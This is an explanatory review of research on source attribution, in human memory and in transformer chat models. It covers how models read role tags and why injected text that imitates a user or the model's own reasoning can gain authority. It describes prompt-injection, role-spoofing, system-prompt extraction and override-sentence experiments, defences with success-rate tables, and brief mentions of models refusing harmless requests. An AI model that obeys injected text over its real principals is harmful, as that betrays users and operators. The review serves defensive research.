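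Onyper (2010), in *Some-or-none recollection*, proposed a compromise that fits this evidence well, in which recollection can fail completely but varies in strength when it succeeds. In two experiments, this model fitted people's judgements better than either of its main rivals. *Compensation of Trial-to-Trial Latency Jitter Reveals the Parietal Retrieval Success Effect* reports that, in older adults doing a task with continuous answers, the brain signal associated with successful retrieval was likewise both variable and thresholded.

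None of this shows that people store labels. A participant who marks a point a few degrees from the right one has retrieved an imprecise location, which is more like a feature than a label. People might retrieve either all the features of an event or none of them, which would look all-or-none without any label. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory*, a review, describes a computational model of the brain in which retrieval looks all-or-none when the sources differ considerably. If that is right, the pattern depends on the features of the sources. Graded confidence doesn't count against labels either, since Anderson and Bower's theory allows people to store labels for some words and infer the source of others with varying confidence.

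### When people are given a label

Experimenters can also supply a label and check whether people retain it. In one procedure, they tell people to remember some word pairs and forget others, then test whether people can tell which were which. Bjork and Geiselman (1978) found that people did this impressively well if they had been free to use the cues as they liked, but worse if they had been required to retrieve both kinds of pair during the study phase. Bjork and Geiselman concluded that retrieving a pair for later use was itself "a potent tagging or strengthening operation". Participants received an explicit cue in both conditions, but they seem to have relied heavily on traces of what they had done with each pair, and those traces were less informative when they had done the same with both kinds.

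Labels matter more in ordinary life when they concern trust. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. They attributed the same article to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, for some students and to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, for others. Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of students had moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement had fallen among students with a trusted source and risen among those with a distrusted one, a rise psychologists call the sleeper effect.

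Later researchers often failed to find a rise, and some doubted that it was real. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), found that it does occur under certain conditions. It is more likely if the arguments are initially persuasive and people learn that the source is untrustworthy only after reading them. People who know this in advance can discount the arguments as they read, whereas those who learn it afterwards have to remember both the arguments and the warning, and the warning seems to lose its influence before the arguments do. This fits poorly with Cosmides and Tooby's account, which implies that people should keep a label that marks a claim as doubtful.

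Begg, Anas and Farinacci found a related effect in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992). People heard statements from sources they knew to be truthful or lying, and later judged how true these and some new statements were. They tended to judge a liar's statements less true than a truthful source's, but truer than new ones. Remembering that the source was a liar gave them a reason to reject a statement, but having heard it before made it seem truer, much as reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" had made the name seem famous.

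These effects could arise because people no longer have the label, or because they have it and give it too little weight. Let *f* be the probability that someone accepts a familiar statement when they don't think about its source. Let *r* be the probability that they retrieve the fact that its source was a liar, and *w* the probability that this leads them to reject a statement they would otherwise have accepted. Then

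P(accepts the liar's statement) = *f*(1 − *rw*)

Suppose *f* is 0.7 and people accept half of all new statements. If they remember that a statement came from the liar 20% of the time and always act on that memory, they accept 56% of the liar's statements, more than they accept of new ones. They also accept 56% if they remember the source 40% of the time but act on that memory only half the time. Acceptance rates depend on *r* and *w* only through their product, so they can't show whether people forgot the source or underweighted it.

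Reminding people of the source helps to separate the two. In 1953 Kelman and Hovland played students a talk on the treatment of young offenders, introducing the speaker in either a favourable or an unfavourable way. Three weeks later, the speaker's credibility made little difference to students' opinions unless the experimenters first reminded them who the speaker was, in which case the original difference returned. People evidently still gave the label weight once they had it in mind, so a low *r* explains the sleeper effect better than a low *w*. (Giving a source little weight isn't always a mistake, either, since *Pravda* could print a sound argument about submarines.)

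A reminder can't show whether the students had lost the label or just hadn't thought of it, because it supplies the label again. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation, that people could still know who wrote an article without thinking of the author when the topic came up. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, designed a test that might detect source information people have stored but fail to retrieve. After an ordinary source test, participants encounter each word again with each of the original speakers in turn. A person who does better on this second test must have stored something about the source, though it could be the sound of the voice and not the speaker's name.

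### People with and without the letter in hand

People sometimes remember a source rather than infer it. Most people can learn that *Pravda* printed a certain claim and report this correctly a week later, and calling that an inference from the claim's style or vividness would be strained. The results on imagined voices suggest that not every memory has a source label, but some memories could still have one.

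A human source label is itself a memory. People have to notice the source, store it with the claim, and recall it when the claim comes to mind. The sleeper effect suggests that the last step often fails. A role tag in a model's context window doesn't depend on these steps, because it stays in the text with the words it marks. A chat model is therefore most fairly compared to a person who still has a signed letter in front of them and can attribute it by its signature. That person would need memory and inference only once the letter was gone.

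## What a role tag does inside a transformer

A role tag is one more token in a transformer's input, and the tokens after it contain no information about the role until attention copies it to them. A transformer can use the tag to check the source of a later passage, much as a reader can check the signature on a letter, but only if it has learned to.

### How a role reaches a distant word

When a user asks, "How many legs does a lobster have?", the model first looks up a vector for each token in a table. The table has a single entry for "lobster", so the word starts with the same vector whether it came from a user, a web page or the assistant. At this stage, only its position distinguishes it from other uses of the word. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) starts its analysis from this shared table.

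Each tag has a learned vector in the same embedding table as ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that much of a tag's influence in several open models comes from this one vector, and that instruction tuning makes models rely on it more.

In the format shown earlier, a user's message opens with a special token followed by the ordinary word "user". Moving the role information from there to "lobster" takes two rounds of attention.

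The word "user" begins with the same vector whether it appears at the top of a message or in running text, as in "user manual". In the first round, each token takes in information from the token just before it. The vector for "user" at the top of the message then reflects the opening token that preceded it, so it differs from the vector for "user" in running text.

In the second round, the query at "lobster" matches the keys of role words that follow an opening token, and it matches the latest one most strongly. The value vector at that position holds the role, and attention adds it to the representation of "lobster". Later tokens can then get the role from "lobster" instead of the tag.

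Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, wrote out a circuit of this kind and proved that it works. In their version, each token of the assistant's answer finds out whether the previous message came from the user or a tool, but the principle is the same. In the second round, position *j* gets the attention score

κ*j* + β(*r*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ)

where *r*ⱼ is 1 for the words "user" and "tool" and 0 for any other, and *s*ⱼ is 1 if an opening token came just before and 0 if not. A role word in a tag scores 2β from the second term, the "user" in "user manual" scores only β, and most words score 0. The first term favours later positions, so the most recent tag beats earlier ones. In a text of *T* tokens, being recent can add at most κ*T*, so if β = 2κ*T*, no ordinary word can outscore a tag just by coming later. With a large enough κ, more than three-quarters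 of the attention goes to the right role word.

A trained model may match tags much less strongly, and every other token also gets a share of the attention. Suppose the tag's score is 6.8 higher than every other token's. With 100 other tokens, the tag gets 90% of the attention, because *e*^6.8 is about 900 and 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. With 10,000 other tokens, it gets 8%. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly expected tags to weaken in long texts because only a few tokens carry the role.

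### Why training may not teach this

Current models have dozens of layers, more than enough for a two-layer circuit, but fine-tuning never directly rewards a model for using one. In ordinary conversations, short requests come under the user's tag and blocks of structured data come under the tool's, so a model that inferred the role from the content would answer just as well as one that read the tag.

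A model with only two weights shows the problem. Suppose it judges whether a passage came from the user or from a tool. Let *tag* be +1 for the user's tag and −1 for the tool's, and let *style* be +1 if the passage reads like a user's message and −1 if it reads like a tool's output. Then

log-odds that the user wrote it = *w*_tag × *tag* + *w*_style × *style*

In training, the tag and the style always agree. A model with weights of 5 for the tag and 1 for style gives a user's message log-odds of 6, which is a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶), or 99.75%, that it came from the user. A second model with the weights swapped gives the same result. If a tool then returns text that reads like a user's request, the first model's log-odds are −5 + 1 = −4, so it follows the tag and assigns a 98% probability to the tool as the source. The second model's log-odds are −1 + 5 = 4, so it follows the style and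 assigns a 98% probability to the user.

This illustration isn't based on measurements of a real model, but it also suggests why more training of the same kind wouldn't help. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its cue, so if the cues always agree, both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. A model might start fine-tuning with weights of 0 and 4, because it was pretrained on a great deal of text in recognisable styles but few role tags. Adding 1 to each weight produces the second model.

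Examples in which the cues conflict do help. If the style were wrong and the tag right in 1% of training examples, the second model's average loss would be about 16 times the first's. But a real model can use many content cues, so developers would need examples in which the tag conflicts with each one. Treating the cues as adding up is at least realistic. Ye and colleagues used classifiers that identify roles from a model's internal activations, and found that tags, imitated style and explicit statements about who is speaking all affect the same internal representation.

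Edelman and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to see which cue it would learn. In their artificial conversations, user and tool messages used words from different distributions, and the right distribution for the assistant's reply depended on which kind of message came just before it. Of the pretraining conversations, 90% had no role markers and the rest had labels made of ordinary tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on conversations with special role tokens. It became almost perfect on ordinary conversations, but it failed when a tool's message contained words from the user's distribution. Nearly all its attention went to nearby words and very little to the tags.

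This is content-based attribution, and the researchers' formula for it resembles the Bayesian one for human memory. Each word *x* contributes log[P(*x* | user) / P(*x* | tool)], so a word four times as common in users' messages as in tools' output contributes about 1.4 in favour of the user. The first layer averages these contributions over nearby words, and the second layer uses the result. Edelman and colleagues showed that the same two layers can carry out either this rule or the tag-reading rule, depending only on their weights.

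Next they added training conversations in which the content was misleading but the tag was correct. The model began to use structure, and misleading content no longer misled it. However, it now treated imitation markers made of ordinary tokens as real. None of the conversations used after pretraining contained imitation markers, so a model that treated them as real did just as well in training as one that ignored them. Fine-tuning gave similarly narrow protection in Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model. Fine-tuning it to resist misleading content helped only slightly against imitation markers, and fine-tuning it to resist imitation markers did not help against misleading content.

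### Shortcuts in place of roles

Developers had already been training models on conversations containing hostile instructions, and the models did well in tests. Wang and colleagues doubted that this showed an understanding of roles. The hostile text was always in the user's message, in both training and testing, so a model could succeed by recognising hostile wording wherever it appeared.

To check, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data of this kind. They then gave it system messages that set up assistants for finance, law, healthcare and other fields, with instructions to refuse certain requests. They followed each system message with a request the model should refuse. They also added a sentence telling the model to disregard the restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. That sentence ought to carry more weight in the system message.

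| Model | Refusals with the override in the user's message | Refusals with the override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after it | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The fine-tuning had almost eliminated the effect of the role. A model that reacted only to the wording of the override would produce the same figures, so good results on the usual tests are weak evidence that a model tracks roles. The fine-tuned model's refusals could still be defensible, since a system message that imposes a restriction and then cancels it contradicts itself, and refusing is the cautious response.

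Wang and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which a model couldn't succeed by memorising hostile wording. They trained models only on benign conversations, then tested them on hostile messages. The system message always gave the task, and the user's message was always material for that task, even if it looked like a request. For example, the task in one system message was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

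There were about 2,300 such examples, covering 50 tasks. The researchers mainly used the chat version of Llama 3 8B and repeated the work with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They adjusted only the matrices that produce queries and keys, so training directly changed which positions tokens attended to, but not what information they received from those positions.

In the tests, the system message contained an instruction to check a password, and the user tried to extract that message or gain access without the password. Fine-tuning raised Llama's success rate from 10% or less to between 33% and 90%, depending on the test. This looked like evidence that the model had learned to separate the roles.

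But even a simple request from the user to correct a sentence's grammar would make it abandon the password check. Grammar correction resembled the tasks in the training data's system messages, so perhaps the model had learned to obey certain kinds of task rather than a particular role. The researchers tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in their validation data. The text the model was supposed to obey was now the text it was supposed to process, so a model that used the tags should have changed its answers, but its outputs stayed largely the same.

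Adding swapped examples to the training data made task type useless as a cue, and the model did much better, with its success on the hardest test rising from 33% to 72%. But it still had not learned to use the tags. When the researchers put a few general remarks before the password instruction, such as a reminder that the model was an AI assistant, the model often followed the user instead. In one test, the first insertions cut its success from 100% to below 50%. The same remarks did much less harm when they came after the instruction.

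The remarks might have confused the model through their meaning, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting blank tokens and, separately, changing only the position numbers of the password instruction. Both had the same effect. The further the instruction was from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. It had apparently learned that whatever comes first is the system message, which was true of every conversation it had trained on. The researchers suggest that pretraining makes models very good at marking the first few tokens of a text but trains them little on role tags.

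Position also matters in models that nobody has fine-tuned for such an experiment, but its effect varies. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions while varying position and role separately. When two instructions shared a message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the instructions came in separate messages. The system tag did not guarantee priority. When the task was to choose a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. The differences ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

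These experiments measure which instruction a model follows, but a model might correctly identify an instruction's source and still give the instruction the wrong weight. The results with swapped contents are harder to explain that way, because the tags made almost no difference to the model's behavior.

### Strengthening the boundary

If models rely too little on tags because other cues are easier to learn, a stronger marker might help. In the two-weight example, suppose the tag cue is ±3 instead of ±1. Gradient descent then changes the tag's weight three times as fast, and each unit of weight contributes three times as much, so the tag's contribution grows nine times as fast as style's. Suppose again that style contributes 4 at the start and the tag nothing. By the time the total reaches 6, the tag contributes 1.8 and style 4.2. When the cues conflict, the model still follows style, but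 with 92% confidence instead of the 98% it had with the ±1 tag. If neither cue contributed anything at the start, the tag would end up contributing 5.4 and style 0.6, and the model would follow the tag. So a stronger marker should help most when the model doesn't already rely on another cue.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of strengthening the boundary between system and user text. One was to train the vectors of the tag tokens along with the other trained parameters. The other was to add a gap, *d*, of 256 or 512 between the position numbers of the system and user text. If the last system token was at position *k*, they numbered the first user token *k* + 1 + *d* instead of the usual *k* + 1 and continued counting from there.

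The Llama models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them, *i* − *j*. Shifting the user's message by *d* positions adds *d* to every distance between a user token and a system token, but leaves the distances within each message unchanged. The attention scores between a user token and the system message can therefore reflect that the system message is far away, even if the token comes early in the user's message.

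The table shows how often Llama 3 8B responded correctly to the hostile messages. The last column is for ordinary tags and positions, with swapped examples added to the training data.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained tag vectors | Shifted positions | Swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, first set | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Extraction, second set | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
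| Extraction, third set | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| Gaining access | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

Training the tag vectors made little difference. Shifted positions helped a lot on the third set of extraction attempts and slightly on two other tests, but hurt somewhat on the first. With Gemma, they raised success on the two harder tests from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%; the other two were already at or near 100%. On Llama, however, better training data helped more than shifted positions on three of the tests and equally on the other. Combining the two worked even better. In both model families, models with shifted positions were less sensitive to remarks before the main instruction than models with ordinary positions when the training data included swapped examples.

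The shift did little harm to Llama's performance. Its accuracy on honest password checks fell from 98% to 97% with a shift of 256 and to 96% with a shift of 512, and its answers to everyday requests differed from the original model's no more than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. However, these conversations had just one system message and one user message. A long conversation has many boundaries, and the experiments don't show whether a gap at each one would keep several roles apart.

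### Marking every token

A more direct remedy is to give every token its own mark, so that "lobster" carries the user role before any attention takes place. Wu and colleagues did this with what they call instructional segment embeddings. The model learns one vector for each role, and the software adds it to the vector of every token in that role:

starting vector = token vector + role vector

They used four roles, for system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. With one vector of 4,096 entries for each role, this adds only 16,384 parameters to a model that has several billion.

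After fine-tuning on benign data, Llama 2 13B resisted 66% of familiar kinds of hostile instruction with role vectors, compared with 51% with special tag tokens alone. Resistance to the most effective kind rose from 7% to 40%. When the training data also contained hostile instructions, both versions resisted nearly all the familiar kinds, but role vectors raised resistance to unfamiliar ones from 83% to 90%. On a broader benchmark with Llama 3 8B, the average gain was as much as 19 percentage points. Role vectors had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers in the first set of experiments and sometimes improved it in the second, though two of three models became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

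Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found a much smaller benefit from the same method. When they tested Llama 2 13B on a similar benchmark, familiar attacks succeeded 45% of the time with tags and 44% with role vectors. They used different training examples and also gave the tag-only model a prompt explaining which parts were instructions and which were data, so that model may have been a stronger baseline.

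Their own design rotates vectors instead of adding to them. The software leaves instruction vectors unchanged, but splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*), a 90-degree rotation. This preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between different data tokens, while placing "lobster" as data at right angles to "lobster" as an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

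The researchers tested models by putting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. The separation score is the share of instructions that a model ignored in the data part, out of those it carried out in the instruction part. Compared with tags, rotation raised this score by between 12 percentage points (Llama 2 7B) and 44 points (Mistral 7B), although the training data contained no hostile examples. It also lowered the average success rate of hostile instructions hidden in data, from 15% to 5% on one benchmark and from 46% to 28% on another. Results against hostile users were less consistent. Their success rate fell by about 9 points on two benchmarks, 3 on a third and none on a fourth.

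Zverev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a token's internal representation whether it was part of an instruction or of data. In Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary tags, the classifiers became reliable only after several layers, as one would expect if attention has to supply the role. With rotation, the classifiers were perfect from the start and remained the most accurate in later layers. With added role vectors, they were also perfect at the start, but their accuracy later fell to about the level of ordinary tags.

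A classifier might detect information that the model does not use. The researchers therefore took the rotated model and gave hidden instructions the vectors they would have had if marked as instructions, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then carried out almost twice as many of the hidden instructions, so it was using the marks.

*Role embeddings: making authorship more salient to LLMs* (Panickssery and Ackerman, 2025) gives one possible reason why added vectors fade. When developers add role vectors to a finished model, the unfamiliar input at first makes its predictions worse. Further training can fix this by teaching the model either to use the new information or to subtract the vectors and process the input as before. Nobody has shown that the models Zverev and colleagues tested learned to subtract the vectors.

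Panickssery and Ackerman studied long user messages that contain a fake conversation in which the assistant repeatedly misbehaves. The more examples such a message contains, the more likely a model is to continue the pattern. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the overall likelihood, but further examples still increase it at the same rate. In Llama 3, adding role vectors reduced that rate, and adding them at every layer worked better than adding them only at the start. However, the model with role vectors was worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning at continuing a sequence of numbers, a task that depends on learning from earlier examples. The researchers recommend introducing role vectors at the beginning of instruction tuning, before the model has learned to do without them.

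Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, also added role vectors at every layer, learning a separate set for each. For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels of authority, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total. Simple handwritten attacks almost never worked against any of the marking methods, so the next table gives success rates for an automated attack that uses the model's weights to search for effective wording. "Examples" means the model learned only from good answers, and "preferences" means it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

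| Model | Training | Tags only | Role vector at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Examples | 38% | 48% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Preferences | 29% | 47% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Examples | 88% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Preferences | 32% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Examples | 77% | 20% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferences | 13% | 4% | 3% |

Vectors at every layer did best in every row, while vectors at the input alone did worse than tags in the smallest model. The training method also mattered. With tags only, training Llama 3.1 8B on preferences instead of examples lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 13%, even though the attack had four times as many search steps against the models trained on preferences. That improvement is nearly as large as the one from adding vectors at every layer. Ordinary performance mostly stayed about the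 same, except for a 4.2% loss in Llama 3.1 8B when it was trained on examples.

All of these results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and nearly all from conversations with a single request and reply. The rotation method distinguishes only two roles so far, and Zverev and colleagues leave further roles and longer conversations to later work.

### Designs from 2026

Some newer designs combine several markers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) marks five levels of authority in the input to Llama 3.1 8B, using special tokens at the start and end of each section and a role vector on every token inside it. The software selects the vector based on the special tokens, so the two kinds of marker always agree.

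*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single string with parallel streams for the user's words, the model's reasoning and its replies, so the model can read, think and write at the same time. Each stream has its own role vector and its own position count, starting from zero. A token can draw on earlier tokens in any stream. The researchers report that this design makes models more resistant to hostile instructions in their input. Almost no existing text records several streams at once, so they use other language models to write new training data.

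Edelman and colleagues note that studies of role vectors, shifted positions and separate streams have not tested these designs against imitation special tokens. In principle, the designs should be less vulnerable to such imitations, because the software assigns the marks and nothing a user types can change them. But a model could still learn to give the marks less weight than the content, as it can with tags.

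Marks on every token would not help a model recognise a prefill, because the software would add the assistant's vector to those words too.

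## Which cue models follow when role tag and style conflict

Ye and colleagues directly measured which role a model represented each token as having, before the model wrote anything. They did this because which instruction a model obeys doesn't show what role it represented the instruction as having. When a passage's tag and style disagreed, the represented role mostly matched the style.

### How role probes work

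A role probe is a classifier that takes a token's activations, the list of numbers that represents it at one layer, and gives a probability for each role. If the probe were trained on real conversations with the tags as the correct answers, it could succeed by detecting style, because tag and style agree in those conversations.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage inside the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text in turn. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, would appear five times with identical words. The probe is given the activations of the words but not of the tags themselves, so it can only tell the copies apart by how the tags changed the words' activations.

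Position could also have revealed the roles. In many models a reply comes after a block of reasoning, so text under the assistant tag would always start later than text under the other tags. The researchers filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the text under the other tags.

The probe is a logistic regression. For a token with activations *h*, the probability of role *r* is

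P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

where training the probe sets *w* and *b* for each role and leaves the model itself unchanged. A passage's reasoning score (which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after chain of thought) is the average of P(reasoning | *h*) over its tokens. The other roles have scores of the same kind.

A reasoning score of 85% means that, by the probe's measure, the passage's activations closely resemble those of web text inside reasoning tags. The probe, not the model, computes this probability, and the model may not use the information it is based on. The scores for all the roles also add up to 100%, even when the passage resembles none of them.

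### A conversation about tomatoes

In the clearest demonstration, Ye and colleagues ran a conversation through gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. In the conversation, a user asks how to grow tomatoes and then whether to plant them indoors or outdoors, and the model reasons and replies after each question. The researchers ran the same words with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags.

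The table gives each kind of text's score for its original role.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

The probe identified the roles well when the tags were correct, although it had been trained only on web text. It did almost as well without any tags, which is surprising because it had learned to detect only tags. Something in the text must have been changing the activations in the same way as a tag, most likely its style.

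In the last version, where tag and style conflicted, the reasoning stood inside user tags but had a user score of only 2%, and the replies had a user score of 1%. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) conclude in their plain-language account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, that the model has no separate features for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". Tag and style both move the activations in the same direction, but style moves them further.

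This result comes from a single conversation, in a model that suits the method unusually well. The probes work only if a linear classifier can separate the roles. Ye and colleagues report that a classifier could separate user text from assistant text in every model they tested, but could separate reasoning in fewer of them. The result for reasoning may therefore not hold in models whose reasoning is harder to separate.

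### The same conflict in four models

In a broader experiment, the researchers tested four open models on 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human-written messages but had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's style. Then they wrapped whole conversations in tool tags, which created the same conflict that arises when a web page contains text that reads like a user's request.

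| Model | User-style text: user score in user tags | User-style text: user score in tool tags | Assistant-style text: assistant score in assistant tags | Assistant-style text: assistant score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

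User-style text in tool tags still scored 76% to 88% as user text and below 20% as tool text. If the tag determined the representation, the user scores would be close to zero. The effect of style was even stronger for assistant-style text.

The tag had some effect, and percentages near 100% make it look smaller than it was. In gpt-oss-20b, the drop from 99.7% to 87.6% lowers the odds that a token is user text from about 330 to 1 down to 7 to 1. In gpt-oss-120b, the odds fall only from about 7.5 to 1 down to 5.8 to 1. These odds are rough because they come from average scores. In the earlier two-weight example's terms, style has the larger weight in all four models, but the tag's weight isn't zero.

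Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and found that style outweighed the tags from the early layers onward. Untagged text often scored between the correctly tagged and wrongly tagged versions, as expected if a tag shifts the activations slightly in one direction or the other.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Within the gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model responded less to the wrong tag than the 20-billion-parameter one, so there is no sign that size helps, but this compares only two models from one developer. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt the probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model using 700 web documents, though it presents its results as exploratory. Outsiders can't probe the largest closed models because they can't see the activations. Ye and colleagues note that newer closed models mostly resist text that imitates their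 reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to rely less on anything that sounds like reasoning, including their own, but this is a guess based on the models' behavior.

### Position as a sign of system text

System messages can contain almost anything, so style is less useful for recognising them, but they nearly always come first. Wang and colleagues had already found that their fine-tuned models treated whatever came first as the system message. Ye and colleagues looked for the same tendency in the activations of gpt-oss-20b.

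In one experiment, researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. The first few tokens of the conversation had system scores close to 100%, although they were untagged ordinary chat. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system message came at the start, its score began high but fell quickly within the message.

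Position did not predict role in the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't have learned this association from that data. The model must represent early text much as it represents text in system tags. This could explain why long system messages tend to lose their authority, since the later a part appears, the less the model represents it as system text. However, Ye and colleagues tested only one model, and they note that developers differ greatly in how they train models on system messages.

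### What the probes may miss

A low score for the tagged role doesn't prove that the activations have lost information about the tag. With five roles, the scores depend on only four directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the information could remain in the others.

It could even survive in a direction that the probe uses. Suppose a token's activations are just two numbers. User style adds 4 to the first number and nothing to the second. A user tag adds 1 to both, and a tool tag subtracts 1 from both. On web text with no particular style, the two numbers are equally informative, so a probe would give them equal weight. Let it add them up and treat the total as the log-odds that the token is user text:

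- user-style text in user tags: (4 + 1) + 1 = 6, or 99.75%
- user-style text in tool tags: (4 − 1) − 1 = 2, or 88%

These scores almost exactly match gpt-oss-20b's. Yet the second number alone always identifies the tag, and a later layer could use it. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-20b works this way, but the published scores don't rule it out. One way to check would be to train another probe to identify the tag in conversations where tag and style conflict.

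Even if the model's representation of the word "tomatoes" contains little information about its tag, a later token can attend to the tag directly. The probes measure how the model represents the words of a passage, but its response to those words may also depend on other information.

Models can represent the same words differently depending on a cue outside them. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two models messages that asked them either to carry out a command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", or to summarise a note containing the same command. Some messages put the command in quotation marks and others did not. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, then tested the probes on messages that reversed the relationship between quotation marks and whether the command was meant to be carried out.

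The probes' AUROC was 0.92 in both models. This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. All the instructions and data were inside user messages, so the results are not direct evidence about role tags, but they show that a model can judge the status of a command without relying on the command's own wording.

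Yu and colleagues also found that a model may not act on information that a probe can detect. They took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and replaced one request's activations with the other's, only along the direction that separated instructions from data. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the swap never changed the chosen tool at layers 8 to 16, although a probe could already detect there whether a command was an instruction or data. At layers 18 to 22, it changed 82% to 98% of the choices.

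The later result is hard to interpret because both requests were real instructions. A direction that represented only the difference between instructions and data shouldn't have carried much information about which tool to use. The experiment supports the claim that readable information can have little influence more strongly than the claim that a text's status as an instruction or as data determines the choice of tool.

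### Whether the represented role affects behavior

In Ye and colleagues' experiments with hostile text, models acted more often on text that they represented as having a trusted role. This correlation suggests that the scores measure something important, but it does not show whether the represented role causes the behavior.

Mogford repeated the work on gpt-oss-20b and obtained the main results in the same direction, but doubted the causal explanation. Style might change both the probe's score and the model's behavior without what the probe measures causing the behavior. When Mogford compared text in the model's reasoning style with a plainer version, about 95% of the difference in activations lay outside the directions that the probe reads. Among texts in the same style, the probe's scores no longer predicted the model's behavior.

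Mogford tested for causation by changing the activations without changing the text. Moving them along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on behavior. But moving them along a direction chosen to change the behavior also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. Replacing the activations of whole passages did change behavior, but so did random changes of the same size. The tests used only 16 requests and do not settle the question of causation.

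One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions measure the model's role feature after the fact and need not be the ones that cause it. On this view, better evidence comes from an experiment that kept a request the same and changed only the source given for it in the surrounding text. The author conceded that the evidence on reasoning style is messier, because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

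A follow-up, *steering role confusion*, found a direction that worked: the average difference in activations between the same text labelled as a user's and as a tool's. Moving the activations of text in a tool's output towards the user side raised both its user score and the rate at which gpt-oss-20b acted on it, and moving them towards the tool side lowered both. This is fairly good evidence that representing text as a user's makes the model more likely to obey it, but it doesn't show the same for reasoning style. Because the labels were plain words rather than real tags, the experiment also doesn't measure how much a tag contributes to the represented role.

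### Misperceiving a role and disregarding it

A model that follows the system message in 30% of conflicts might identify the roles correctly every time but usually disregard them. It might also never identify them and follow whichever instruction is easier, which happens to be the system message's 30% of the time.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models from 2024 handled conflicts between system and user messages. In one example, the system message demanded at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. The test combined six kinds of conflict with 100 tasks, and each pair of demands was also swapped between the system and user messages, making 1,200 prompts. Given only one demand, the models met it 75% to 91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, they followed the system message alone in only 10%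 to 46% of cases, averaged over several versions of the test.

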